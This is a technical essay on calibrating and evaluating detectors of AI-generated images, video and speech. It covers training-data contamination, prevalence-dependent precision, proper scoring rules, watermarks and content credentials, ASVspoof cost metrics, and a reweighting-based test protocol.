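Developers usually take their real images from the web, which now contains many unlabelled fakes. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) found that the number of pages from two AI-image sites, Civitai and Liblib, rose steeply from 2023 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. *Dealing with Synthetic Data Contamination in Online Continual Learning* (2024) had already warned that it was becoming hard to collect images without including AI-generated ones.

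These hidden fakes teach a detector to underrate the evidence. If a share e of the "real" training images are fakes that resemble the labelled ones, the detector learns

learned ratio = true ratio ÷ (1 − e + e × true ratio)

If 5% of the "real" training examples are fakes, a flaw that is actually 20 times as common in fakes as in real media will appear only about 10 times as common. Even a flaw found only in fakes will appear just 20 times as common, so in a feed with 1% fakes, the detector could never give any clip more than a 17% chance of being fake. Contamination in a test set inflates the measured false-positive rate, by about four points if 5% of the "real" test images are fakes and the detector catches 80% of them.

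The same contamination may be useful in pre-training, where nobody labels the images as real or fake. Zhou and colleagues put a simple classifier on top of general vision models. On images collected from the web and social media, it averaged 94.0% accuracy with the recent model DINOv3 and 63.6% with DINOv3's predecessor. With a version of DINOv3 trained on satellite pictures instead of web images, the classifier caught only about 12% of fakes, compared with about 90% for the web-trained version. Satellite pictures differ from web images in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that their comparison was not fully controlled. Still, their results suggest that developers should clean the labelled "real" class first and worry less about the pre-training data.

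Old photographs are one source of clean real images. *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (2023) used 120,000 profile photos that LinkedIn members had uploaded between January 2019 and 1 December 2022, all from accounts with at least 30 days of activity. Few of these can be fakes. But if all the real images are old and all the fakes are new, a detector can learn to recognize old cameras and file formats. Xu and colleagues showed that detectors respond to file formats by saving real and fake images in different formats and then swapping the formats. For eight of ten trained detectors, the average AUC changed by 5.7 to 35.7 points.

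Each recent image labelled real needs its own evidence. For *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), reviewers checked 638 real photographs and 600 AI images against sources such as the original photograph, a disclosure or an investigation. Cameras that sign their pictures could supply more of this evidence. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) compares a questioned picture with a camera-verified one to establish separately whether it came from a camera, whether someone restyled it, and whether its content has changed. Signed photographs would over-represent people who own such cameras, so they would work best alongside photographs with known dates. The fakes would need to be saved in the same formats as both.

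### The date, the source and the current share as inputs

A vision-language model accepts text, so a developer can tell it when and where a clip appeared and what share of such clips is currently synthetic. The hard part is making the model's answers depend on this information. The training method below is a proposal, and its figures are illustrative.

The developer sorts the training clips into groups with different shares of fakes, and states each group's share, its date and its source in the prompt. Similar clips appear in groups with 1% fakes and in groups with 30%. Among clips with evidence as strong as the smeared smoke, 17% are fake in the 1% groups and 90% in the 30% groups. A model that ignored the prompt would have to give all of these clips the same probability. If the two kinds of group are equally large, the most accurate single probability is 79%, which is far too high for the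 1% groups and too low for the 30% groups. Training that penalizes inaccurate probabilities would therefore push the model to use the stated share.

The training data needs both real and fake clips from every date and every source. Otherwise the model may learn that anything from 2026 is fake. The prompts should also include some false figures from unreliable sources, so that the model doesn't learn to accept whatever share a user states. The fixed-clip test can then show whether the model's answers change by the right amount, including for shares and sources that did not appear in training.

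A detector that outputs a likelihood ratio doesn't need this training, because ordinary software can add the log-odds of the current share to the log of that ratio. A developer could also ask a vision-language model for a likelihood ratio and have a program do the arithmetic, but that would work only if the model estimates the ratio well.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, so the model learns to guess confidently.

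A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probabilities under which stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score, for example, penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real item. If a clip has a probability p of being fake, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

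The model's answer affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. For a clip with a 30% chance of being fake, the average penalty is 0.21 for the honest answer of 30%, 0.25 for an answer of 50%, and 0.30 for an answer of 0%.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, the average penalty for the same clip would be 0.3 + 0.4q, which the model would minimize by answering 0%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that two recent rewards for calibration are not proper scoring rules, so they don't necessarily encourage calibrated answers.

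Damani and colleagues added the Brier penalty to the usual reward and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
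| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Usual reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The penalty cost almost no accuracy, but the improvement in calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions.

They also proved that adding the Brier penalty doesn't reward a model for giving worse answers, whereas adding the logarithmic score can. If a model gives an answer it is 50% sure of and says so, its expected reward with the logarithmic score is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get 0 by giving a nonsensical answer with 0% confidence. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.25. The incentive to give worse answers doesn't arise if the model states only the probability that a clip is fake, because it has no answer to choose.

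*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) extended the method to vision-language models. Their models output one confidence score for what they see in a picture and another for their reasoning. The researchers had no labels for whether the models perceived the pictures correctly, so they estimated this partly from how much a model's output changed when they hid 80% of the picture. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 visual problems. Its average calibration error over 13 benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098, compared with 0.167 for the best existing method, and its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. The benchmarks covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, not whether pictures were real, so using this reward for synthetic media remains a proposal.

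Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for that. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that when the developer knows the correct label, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without the random variation of sampled answers. Reinforcement learning would still be useful for a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a probability.

Training with a scoring rule calibrates a model's probabilities only for the mix of real and fake items in the training data, so the developer also has to vary the share of fakes during training and state that share in the prompt.

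### Letting the model say that it cannot tell

If only correct verdicts earn a reward, "cannot tell" earns no more than a wrong answer. A developer could give it, say, 80% of the reward for a correct verdict, so that the model does best to give a verdict only when it is at least 80% sure. For the smeared smoke, it should answer "real" if 1% of clips are fake, "cannot tell" if 5% are, and "fake" if 30% are. The right amount of credit depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does, so the model should also state its probability.

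An uncertain answer can also trigger a further check. The detector in *CoCoVideo* (2026) classifies high-confidence cases itself and passes the rest to a general multimodal model, which checks whether the scene is physically plausible.

Both approaches work poorly when a detector is confidently wrong about unfamiliar fakes. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) trained a detector on fakes from the generator Stable Diffusion and tested several rules for rejecting uncertain predictions. A rule based on the detector's probability rejected all of the detector's misses on Stable Diffusion fakes, but only 33% on Midjourney, 9% on VQDM and under 1% on StyleGAN3. On BigGAN fakes, it rejected 68% of the correct detections but only 18% of the misses. A model trained on old fakes to output "cannot tell" may therefore rarely do so for the new fakes it gets wrong.

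### Watermarks and content credentials

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark that a generator embeds in the picture itself. Content credentials, which follow an industry specification called C2PA, attach to the file a signed manifest of its origin, edits and any use of AI. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to add them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

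A readable mark can outweigh almost any prior. In October 2026, the fact-checking site Lead Stories investigated a video of an officer freeing a bear cub. Its article *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that a commercial detector gave a 92.7% probability of AI generation, and that OpenAI's Verify tool then found a SynthID mark. If such a tool found marks on 40% of fakes and 0.1% of real items, a mark would multiply the odds that an item is fake by 400. That would raise a prior of 1% to 80% and a prior of 30% to over 99%.

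An AI tool's watermark shows that the tool processed the file, but the scene may still be real. For example, *WildAIGC-Bench* includes a picture of an arrival at a hospital. Investigators reported a watermark in the picture, and the post had disclosed that it was enhanced with AI.

A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a readable one. Suppose 30 of 100 clips are fake and 12 of the fakes have readable marks. That leaves 18 fakes among 88 unmarked clips, so an unmarked clip is still about 20% likely to be fake.

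| Fakes with a readable mark | Chance that an unmarked item is fake, 11% prior | Chance that an unmarked item is fake, 30% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 28% |
| 40% | 7% | 20% |
| 65% | 4% | 13% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% |

The share of synthetic images with a readable watermark can change within a day. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 posted on X in April 2026. OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in none of the 145 posted before 25 April and in 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. It found none in 200 real photographs. So a missing watermark was no evidence against an image being from GPT-Image-2 on 24 April, but from the next day it cut the odds of that to about a third of what they would otherwise be. OpenAI did not announce the change until 19 May.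 To interpret a missing watermark, a model needs the date and a record of when each generator began marking its output.

Most popular generators now mark their output. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable signals in 15 of the 17 files from their upload test. Six of the ten tools attached content credentials, and three (Gemini and the tools from OpenAI and Runway) used SynthID. EU law has required machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on the market.

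Many marks don't survive publication. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip content credentials, and Ali found none left on the images from X. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files from the platforms, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's tools could read. People can also remove visible watermarks, as NewsGuard did with Sora's. Someone who wants to deceive has more reason to remove them, so readable marks are probably rarer among misleading fakes than among fakes in general.

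The tools that read watermarks also miss some marked content. Lead Stories notes that Gemini recognizes SynthID only in content from Google's own tools, even though other companies use the watermark. A chatbot that relies on Gemini alone would not detect any SynthID watermark in an image from OpenAI.

A missing camera signature is weak evidence that a clip is fake until most cameras sign their files and platforms preserve the signatures. If only 2% of real clips arrive with a readable signature, its absence multiplies the odds of a fake by 1.02. *Origin Lens* (2026), a checking app, sensibly gives files without a manifest their own orange signal, with green for valid credentials and purple for signs of AI generation. Even a valid signature doesn't prove that a scene was real, because someone can use a signing camera to film a fake on a screen.

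### Overcorrection

Many current models need to become more suspicious. On the text-rich images in *TextFake*, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 97% of the real images but only 38% of the fakes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified 99% and 51%. But a developer who tries to correct this can overcorrect and produce a model that rejects real footage.

Scores on fakes alone can hide such a failure. The detector LOTA had 98.5% balanced accuracy on the older GenImage benchmark. When Jiang and colleagues tested it on images from seven newer generators, it flagged about 90% of the fakes, more than nearly any other detector, but classified fewer than 9% of the real images as real. Another detector, Effort, classified only about 40% of them as real. The researchers used the versions that the detectors' developers had released, so fake-heavy sampling didn't cause these results.

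Requiring agreement between detectors reduces false alarms. Ali combined four detectors with the SynthID check. Flagging an image when at least one of the five responded caught 98% of fakes but also flagged 28% of real photographs. When Ali required two responses, the system caught 91.5% of fakes and flagged 2% of real photographs. In a feed with 11% fakes, requiring two responses would raise the share of flagged images that are really fake from about 30% to 85%.

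The reward used in training can also discourage overcorrection. A model rewarded only for catching fakes scores best by calling everything fake. The Brier score penalizes this: when only 1% of clips are fake, a model that gives every clip a 90% chance of being fake gets an average penalty of 0.80, compared with 0.01 for a model that always answers 1%. The training data should therefore include groups with very few fakes and plenty of real footage of surprising events. The developer should also set a maximum false-positive rate for each kind of real material, including artwork, screenshots and heavily compressed video, and test whether the model stays within it on footage of events after its training cut-off.

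## Testing calibration over a range of prevalences

Anyone who corrects or retrains a detector needs to know whether its scores will still be right when the share of fakes changes again. A single result on a balanced test set can't show this. The table gives results on 100,000 items for a detector that flags 90% of fakes and 5% of real items.

| Prevalence | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Flagged items that are fake | Passed items that are fake |
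|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 1% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% | 10% |

The detector's balanced accuracy is 92.5% in every row, but its precision, the share of flagged items that are fake, varies with prevalence. Judging a flag without considering prevalence is the base-rate fallacy. Someone who has seen only the last row would trust the detector's flags in the first row, where 98% of them are wrong.

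At low prevalence, precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. If 1% of items are fake, catching every fake instead of 90% would raise the detector's precision only from 15% to 17%. Cutting its false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 48%. Even then, as Jia and colleagues point out, the detector would flag more real items than fake ones.

Prevalence can also change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of image detectors with a single detector, AIDE-ProGAN, and finds that their ranking reverses at 1% prevalence. At that prevalence, 57% of AIDE-ProGAN's flags would be right but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble flags 9.4 times as many real images. With the same error rates on an even mix of real and synthetic images, 99% of AIDE-ProGAN's flags and 94% of the ensemble's would be right, a gap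 a buyer could easily overlook.

### Why equal error rate and AUC miss the problem

The equal error rate (EER), the usual measure for speech detectors, is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real items it wrongly flags. Like the AUC, it doesn't depend on the number of real and fake items. Adding a million real recordings to a test set would leave both figures unchanged if their scores had the same distribution as those of the existing real recordings, but it would greatly reduce the detector's precision.

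Both measures also depend only on how the scores rank the items, so they don't test whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that any rescaling that keeps the items in the same order leaves both the EER and the curve used to calculate the AUC unchanged. A detector could therefore double the log-odds of every score, and so become badly overconfident, without changing either figure.

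Another weakness of the EER is that testers use the test labels to find its threshold. Zhou and Wang took a speech detector with an EER of 0.21% on its own benchmark, fixed the threshold there, and ran it on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of celebrities and politicians. At that threshold, the detector flagged 99.7% of the fakes but also 78.7% of the real recordings. Its EER on the same recordings was 11.2%, which would suggest a weaker but usable detector, because the EER uses a new threshold found from the new labels. At the fixed threshold, a flag multiplies the odds of a fake by only 1.27, so if 5% of recordings were fake, about 6% of the flagged ones would be.

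The data used to set the threshold matters for images too. In *LAION-Mobile*, Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve detectors on real smartphone photos, using 9,115 photos for all but one slow detector. With thresholds that equalized the false positive and false negative rates on a test set of older fakes and real images, several detectors flagged no more than 11% of the photos. With thresholds set the same way on a 2026 test set, those detectors flagged 17% to 91%. The increase partly reflects how poorly the detectors recognized the 2026 fakes. None had an AUC above 62.4% on them, and a detector that weak can equalize its error rates only by flagging about 40% of the real images in the test set. The more useful result is that no detector caught more than 13.5% of the new fakes at thresholds that flagged 5% of real images.

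### Class ratios in deepfake datasets

*SoK*, a 2024 USENIX Security paper by Layton, Tucker and colleagues, gave the first systematic account of this problem for deepfakes. It compared 23 speech, 14 video and 9 image datasets with 15 datasets for detecting intrusions into computer networks, a field that has dealt with rare events for decades. Most of the network datasets consisted mainly of harmless traffic, while the deepfake datasets tended to contain mostly fakes. Speech sets were typically 88% fake, and the ASVspoof 2021 test set was about 97% fake. About 90% of the speech datasets used EER, and about half used no other metric.

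The researchers retrained several published speech detectors to show what EER leaves out. Two had similar EERs, 25.5% and 22.9%, but at their default thresholds the first flagged about 44% of fakes and 9% of real speech, while the second flagged 95% of fakes and 42% of real speech.

They also varied the share of fakes in the training data and tested the resulting detectors on almost 150,000 recordings of real speech. When they cut the share from 90% to 25%, the false-positive rate of one detector, RawNet2, fell from 54.4% to 0.09%. Part of this improvement may have come from the detector learning to recognize LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The researchers changed the ratio by adding real speech from LibriSpeech, and the test also included recordings from it.

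The paper's best-known example is a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month, of which 1 in 1,074 is fake. The centre chooses the detector with the best EER, 4.14% in the researchers' retraining. At its default threshold, this detector flags 99.9% of fakes and 26.9% of real speech. It catches all four fake calls and wrongly flags 1,182 real ones. The paper says that 1 flag in 333 is right, after rounding the precision to 0.3%, but 4 out of 1,186 is closer to 1 in 297. A much simpler detector with an EER of 25.5% catches two of the four fakes and raises 387 false alarms, for a precision of about 1 in 200. (The paper's text gives 38 false alarms, which doesn't fit the detector's 8.8% false-positive rate.)

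The example assumes that fake voices are as common as call-centre fraud, since the 1 in 1,074 comes from fraud statistics. It also assumes that error rates from the ASVspoof test set apply to telephone calls, where they might be quite different, and that the centre leaves the threshold at its default. At the EER threshold, the first detector would still catch nearly all the fake calls and would raise about 182 false alarms instead of 1,182. About 1 flag in 48 would then be right, six times the share at the default threshold, but whoever checks the calls would still have a heavy load.

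Layton and colleagues recommend that researchers report precision at prevalences from 0.01% to 90% and publish the raw score of every test item. Publishing the scores is more valuable, because anyone with the scores and labels can calculate the results for a prevalence that the researchers didn't consider.

### Costs and thresholds in ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of competitions in detecting fake speech. Its fifth edition (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*) replaced EER as the main measure with a weighted measure of errors that depends on an assumed prevalence. The organizers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake, and gave a weight of 1 to rejecting a real recording and 10 to accepting a fake.

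These three numbers determine the best threshold. If a recording has a probability p of being fake, the expected costs of the two possible decisions are

flagging it: (1 − p) × cost of flagging a real item

passing it: p × cost of passing a fake

Flagging is cheaper when p/(1 − p) is greater than the first cost divided by the second. By Bayes' rule, p/(1 − p) is the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, so a detector should flag an item when

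likelihood ratio > (cost of flagging a real item ÷ cost of passing a fake) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence

For ASVspoof 5, the right-hand side is (1 ÷ 10) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 1.9. A recording with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 has a 9% chance of being fake, so a detector that follows these costs flags many recordings that are probably real.

The organizers call this factor β and also use it to score the teams:

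detection cost = β × share of real recordings flagged + share of fakes passed

(Their papers call a rejected real recording a "miss" and an accepted fake a "false alarm", the reverse of the usage here.) A system that passes everything has a cost of 1. The minimum cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data, so it measures how well the scores separate real from fake. The actual cost uses the threshold of 1.9, fixed in advance, so it also measures whether the scores work as likelihood ratios. The next table shows two of the top three systems among those allowed to use outside training data.

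| System | EER | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Cost of log-likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 (first place) | 2.6% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| T27 (third place) | 3.4% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |

The winning system passed every fake at the fixed threshold. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in a second paper titled *ASVspoof 5*, explain that its scores ran from 0 to 1, like probabilities, while the threshold was on the scale of log-likelihood ratios, so every score fell on the "real" side. Converting the scores to log-odds fixed most of the problem. The researchers also recalculated the costs for assumed prevalences from 0.1% to 99.9%. Over much of that range, T45's original scores were no better than passing everything or flagging everything, while T27's had lower costs.

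The cost of log-likelihood ratios, in the last column, doesn't depend on a single threshold. With LR for the likelihood ratio that a detector reports, it is

½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over fakes + average of log₂(1 + LR) over real items]

A detector that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1, and a perfect one scores 0. A reported ratio of 20 adds 0.07 to the first average if the item is fake but 4.39 to the second if it is real, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The measure is useful for comparing detectors before anyone knows the prevalence, but an operator can't use it to work out how many flags will be wrong.

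Calibration can reduce the actual cost without changing the detector. *WeDefense* (2026) fitted Platt-style scaling on the ASVspoof 5 development data, which cut one system's actual cost on that data from 0.121 to 0.047. On the evaluation data, which contains other kinds of fakes, the cost fell from 0.417 to 0.224. The results on the data used to fit the calibration were therefore much too favourable.

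### What researchers report now

Practice has changed unevenly since 2024. In speech, *BreathNet* (2026) follows ASVspoof 5 in reporting the minimum cost and the cost of log-likelihood ratios beside EER. *QBFF* (Firc, Innan and colleagues, 2026) also reports the actual cost, which measures performance at a fixed threshold. Changing one component of a detector lowered its EER on In-the-Wild by 28% but its actual cost by only 12%. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming* (November 2026) still uses EER as its primary measure. It also reports a cost from ASVspoof 2019, which assumed 5% fakes and costs of 1 and 10 before Layton and colleagues criticized such assumptions.

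ASVspoof 5 ranked stand-alone detectors by the minimum cost, which calibration can't affect. This allowed a system with an actual cost of 1 to win. Wang and colleagues say that future editions may rank systems by a measure sensitive to calibration.

For images, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) keeps AUC as its main metric but adds calibration error, confidence intervals and the share of fakes caught at a 1% false-positive rate. Unbalanced test sets remain common. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), 79% of the images are fake, so a model that always answers "fake" gets 79% accuracy and an F1 score of 88%. Three of the tested systems did nearly that. The benchmark also reports specificity, the share of real images that a system labels as real, which is low for such systems.

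### What each error costs with news footage

A detector that passes a fake can lead people to believe in an attack that never happened. If it flags real footage, people may disbelieve a real attack and accuse the person who filmed it of fraud. Such a false positive also helps anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Layton and colleagues cite Tesla's lawyers, who suggested in court that Elon Musk's past statements about self-driving safety could be deepfakes. The lawyers made that argument without a detector's support, but a false positive would make a similar argument seem scientific.

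The ASVspoof 5 weights, which treat a missed fake as ten times as bad as a false alarm, are therefore not an obvious choice for news. There is some reason to give missed fakes less weight. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) argues that the expected catastrophe from fake videos of public figures did not happen in 2024, and that most recorded harm came from intimate images and voice-clone scams. But the evidence about public figures is from 2024, before the current video generators, and the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that each missed fake was harmless. The operator still has to choose the relative weights and should publish them.

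The next table gives the likelihood ratio above which an item should be flagged, for three such judgments.

| Prevalence | Passing a fake is 10 times as bad | Both errors are equally bad | Flagging real footage is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 99 | 990 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 19 | 190 |
| 11% | 0.8 | 8.1 | 81 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 2.3 | 23 |

The smeared smoke in the market-fire clip had a likelihood ratio of 20. An operator who considers passing a fake the worse error should flag the clip in every row, and one who considers flagging real footage worse should never flag it. An operator who considers the two errors equally bad should flag it only if about 5% or more of such clips are fake.

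The harm an error does also depends on what happens after a flag. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, note that a callback before a large bank transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. In a newsroom, a flag might only send the clip to a colleague. Suppose the newsroom assigns a loss of 10 to publicly calling a real clip fake, 5 to passing a fake and 0.5 to a review. It then minimizes its expected loss by passing clips with less than a 10% chance of being fake, labeling those above 95% as fake, and reviewing the rest. The market-fire clip would go to review whether the prior was 1%, 11% or 30%. This calculation assumes that reviewers reach the right answer.

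### Reweighting one test set

A tester doesn't need a new collection of clips for every prevalence. Giving more weight to one class makes a single test set stand in for many feeds:

weight of each fake = prevalence in the feed ÷ share of fakes in the test set

weight of each real item = (1 − prevalence in the feed) ÷ share of real items in the test set

Suppose a test set has 100 fake and 100 real clips, and a detector gives only three possible scores. To represent a feed with 5% fakes, each fake gets a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 and each real clip a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9.

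| Score | Fakes | Real clips | Weighted fakes | Weighted real clips | Share fake at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72 | 8 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 2.0 | 38.0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 72 | 0.8 | 136.8 | 0.6% |

On the original test set, the detector is perfectly calibrated. For example, 72 of the 80 clips that it scores at 0.9 are fake. At 5% prevalence, only 32% of the clips with that score are fake. The calibration error is the average gap between the score and the share of fakes, weighted by the number of clips in each row. At 5% prevalence, the gaps are 58, 45 and 9 points, and the rows contain 11%, 20% and 69% of the clips, so the calibration error is about 22 points.

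Calibration error doesn't measure how well a detector separates real from fake, so the tester also needs the Brier score. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) uses it to compare calibration methods under label shift. The next table gives the results for the same 200 clips at five prevalences. "Corrected" means the tester has adjusted the scores to each prevalence with the prior-correction formula. The last column is for someone who ignores the clips and gives the prevalence as the score for every one.

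| Prevalence | Calibration error, original scores | Brier, original scores | Brier, corrected scores | Brier, always stating the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 points | 0.122 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 22 points | 0.122 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| 11% | 19 points | 0.122 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| 30% | 10 points | 0.122 | 0.109 | 0.210 |
| 50% | 0 points | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.250 |

The uncorrected scores have a Brier score of 0.122 in every row because this detector treats the two classes symmetrically. At 50% prevalence, that is far better than the Brier score of a constant answer equal to the prevalence. At 5% it is much worse, so readers would do better to ignore the detector than to take its scores literally. Correcting the scores fixes this, but at 1% even the corrected scores are barely better than the constant answer. A Brier score therefore means little unless the tester also reports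 the constant answer's Brier score at the same prevalence.

The corrected scores in this example have no calibration error at any prevalence because the detector started out perfectly calibrated. With a less accurate detector, a small error on a balanced set can become large at other prevalences. If 97% of the clips that a detector scores at 0.99 on a balanced set are fake, the error is only two percentage points. At 1% prevalence, the corrected score for those clips is 50%, but only about 25% of them are fake. Testing at several prevalences reveals errors in the likelihood ratio that look small on a balanced set.

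### A full test protocol

1. State the use, the prevalences and the costs. Start from a measured prevalence if there is one, and add values well above and below it. Layton and colleagues suggest going ten times higher and ten times lower. For war footage, 1%, 5%, 11%, 30% and 50% would cover most reasonable assumptions.

2. Collect real and fake items from the same months and subjects. Otherwise the detector may only be recognizing old cameras or particular events. Ho and colleagues recommend pairing each attack with harmless cases that look similar on the surface, which for news means including plenty of real explosions, floods and crashes. Such cases are harder than ordinary ones, so also draw a random sample of real items from the feed, and use that sample to estimate precision. Process all files in the same way.

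3. Write down what counts as real. Von Stryk and Keuper count any camera capture of a physical scene as real, even if the phone's software has heavily processed it. Their photos also show why dates matter, since only 0.03% of the collection they drew from came from phones released in 2021 or later. Count miscaptioned footage as real, and report it separately.

4. Fix the threshold and the calibration before the test. Fit them on earlier, separate data, and don't adjust them after seeing the test labels. For a vision-language model, also fix the prompt and show one clip at a time, so that the other test clips don't influence its assumed prevalence.

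5. Save a raw score for every item and reweight the results to each prevalence. Report precision, the share of fakes missed, the actual and minimum costs, the calibration error and the Brier score. Do this for the original scores, which show the effect of an outdated prior, and for the corrected ones, which show whether the likelihood ratios are right.

6. Check the calibration error for artefacts. It depends on how the tester groups the scores, so *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* uses groups of equal size. When reweighting, give the groups equal total weight, and try several numbers of groups. The CDTS study also found that sorting can bias the measure if the file lists all items of one class first. Tied scores then stay in that order, and some groups end up containing only fakes or only real items. Keeping tied scores in the same group avoids this.

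7. Report each class, source and generator separately as well as together. An average can conceal a lean, as it did for Claude Fable 5 on portraits. It can also conceal thresholds that don't transfer. On the leaderboard by Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), *Speech DF Arena*, one system has an EER of 3.17% when each dataset gets its own threshold and 8.06% when a single threshold has to serve them all. Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026), in *When AUC Misleads*, found that averaging AUCs over separate datasets likewise overstates performance on mixed sources. A pooled figure has its own problem, because one large and easy source can dominate it, which is part of the criticism in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025).

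8. Repeat the test over time. Calibrate on January to March and test on April to June, then calibrate on April to June and test on July to September, and so on. Half-yearly periods were enough to reveal the decline on CONVEX, but a shorter interval is better when new generators appear every few months. Keep one older test set unchanged for comparing versions of the detector.

9. Give intervals, and choose the sample size to make them narrow enough. As in the test for a model's lean, resample whole events.

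At low prevalence, the number of real items in the test set matters most. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and flags 10 of 1,000 real clips, its estimated precision at 1% prevalence is 48%, but uncertainty about the false-positive rate alone gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 65%. With 100 flags among 10,000 real clips, the interval narrows to about 43% to 53%. About 400 fakes are enough to measure a true-positive rate of 90% to within three percentage points. To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent real clips with no false alarms.

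### What reweighting cannot test

Reweighting changes how much each clip counts, but it doesn't reduce sampling error because it adds no new clips. In the example with 200 clips, the estimate of false alarms at a score of 0.9 depends on 8 real clips, each with a weight of 1.9. At a prevalence of 5%, sampling error in that count alone means the share of fakes at that score could be anywhere from about 20% to 52%.

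The method also assumes label shift, meaning that the share of fakes changes but the characteristics of fake and real media do not. A new generator can break this assumption, and reweighting last year's fakes cannot represent its output. A tester who knows which generator made each fake can give more weight to fakes from newer generators, but only the time-split repeats in the protocol show what happens when something unfamiliar appears.

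Some corrections learn from the whole batch of unlabelled items, so their results depend on the mix of real and fake in that batch. Reweighting the final scores does not capture this effect. Zhou and Wang tested a calibration method that treats the highest quarter of scores as one class and the lowest quarter as the other. On In-the-Wild, where 37% of recordings are fake, it cut the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. On a set with 96% fakes, it made the detector accept every recording. A tester has to draw actual batches at each prevalence to find such failures. This also applies to expectation-maximization and any other method that updates its prior from the feed.

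People's behaviour can also change with prevalence. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for each fake may stop checking carefully, a problem that Layton and colleagues call alarm fatigue. Ho and colleagues note that even a correct flag prevents no harm if it comes too late or the recipient ignores it. They propose testing the same scenarios with and without the detector and comparing what people do. For a newsroom, that would mean giving editors a stream of clips with a realistic share of fakes and recording which ones they publish.
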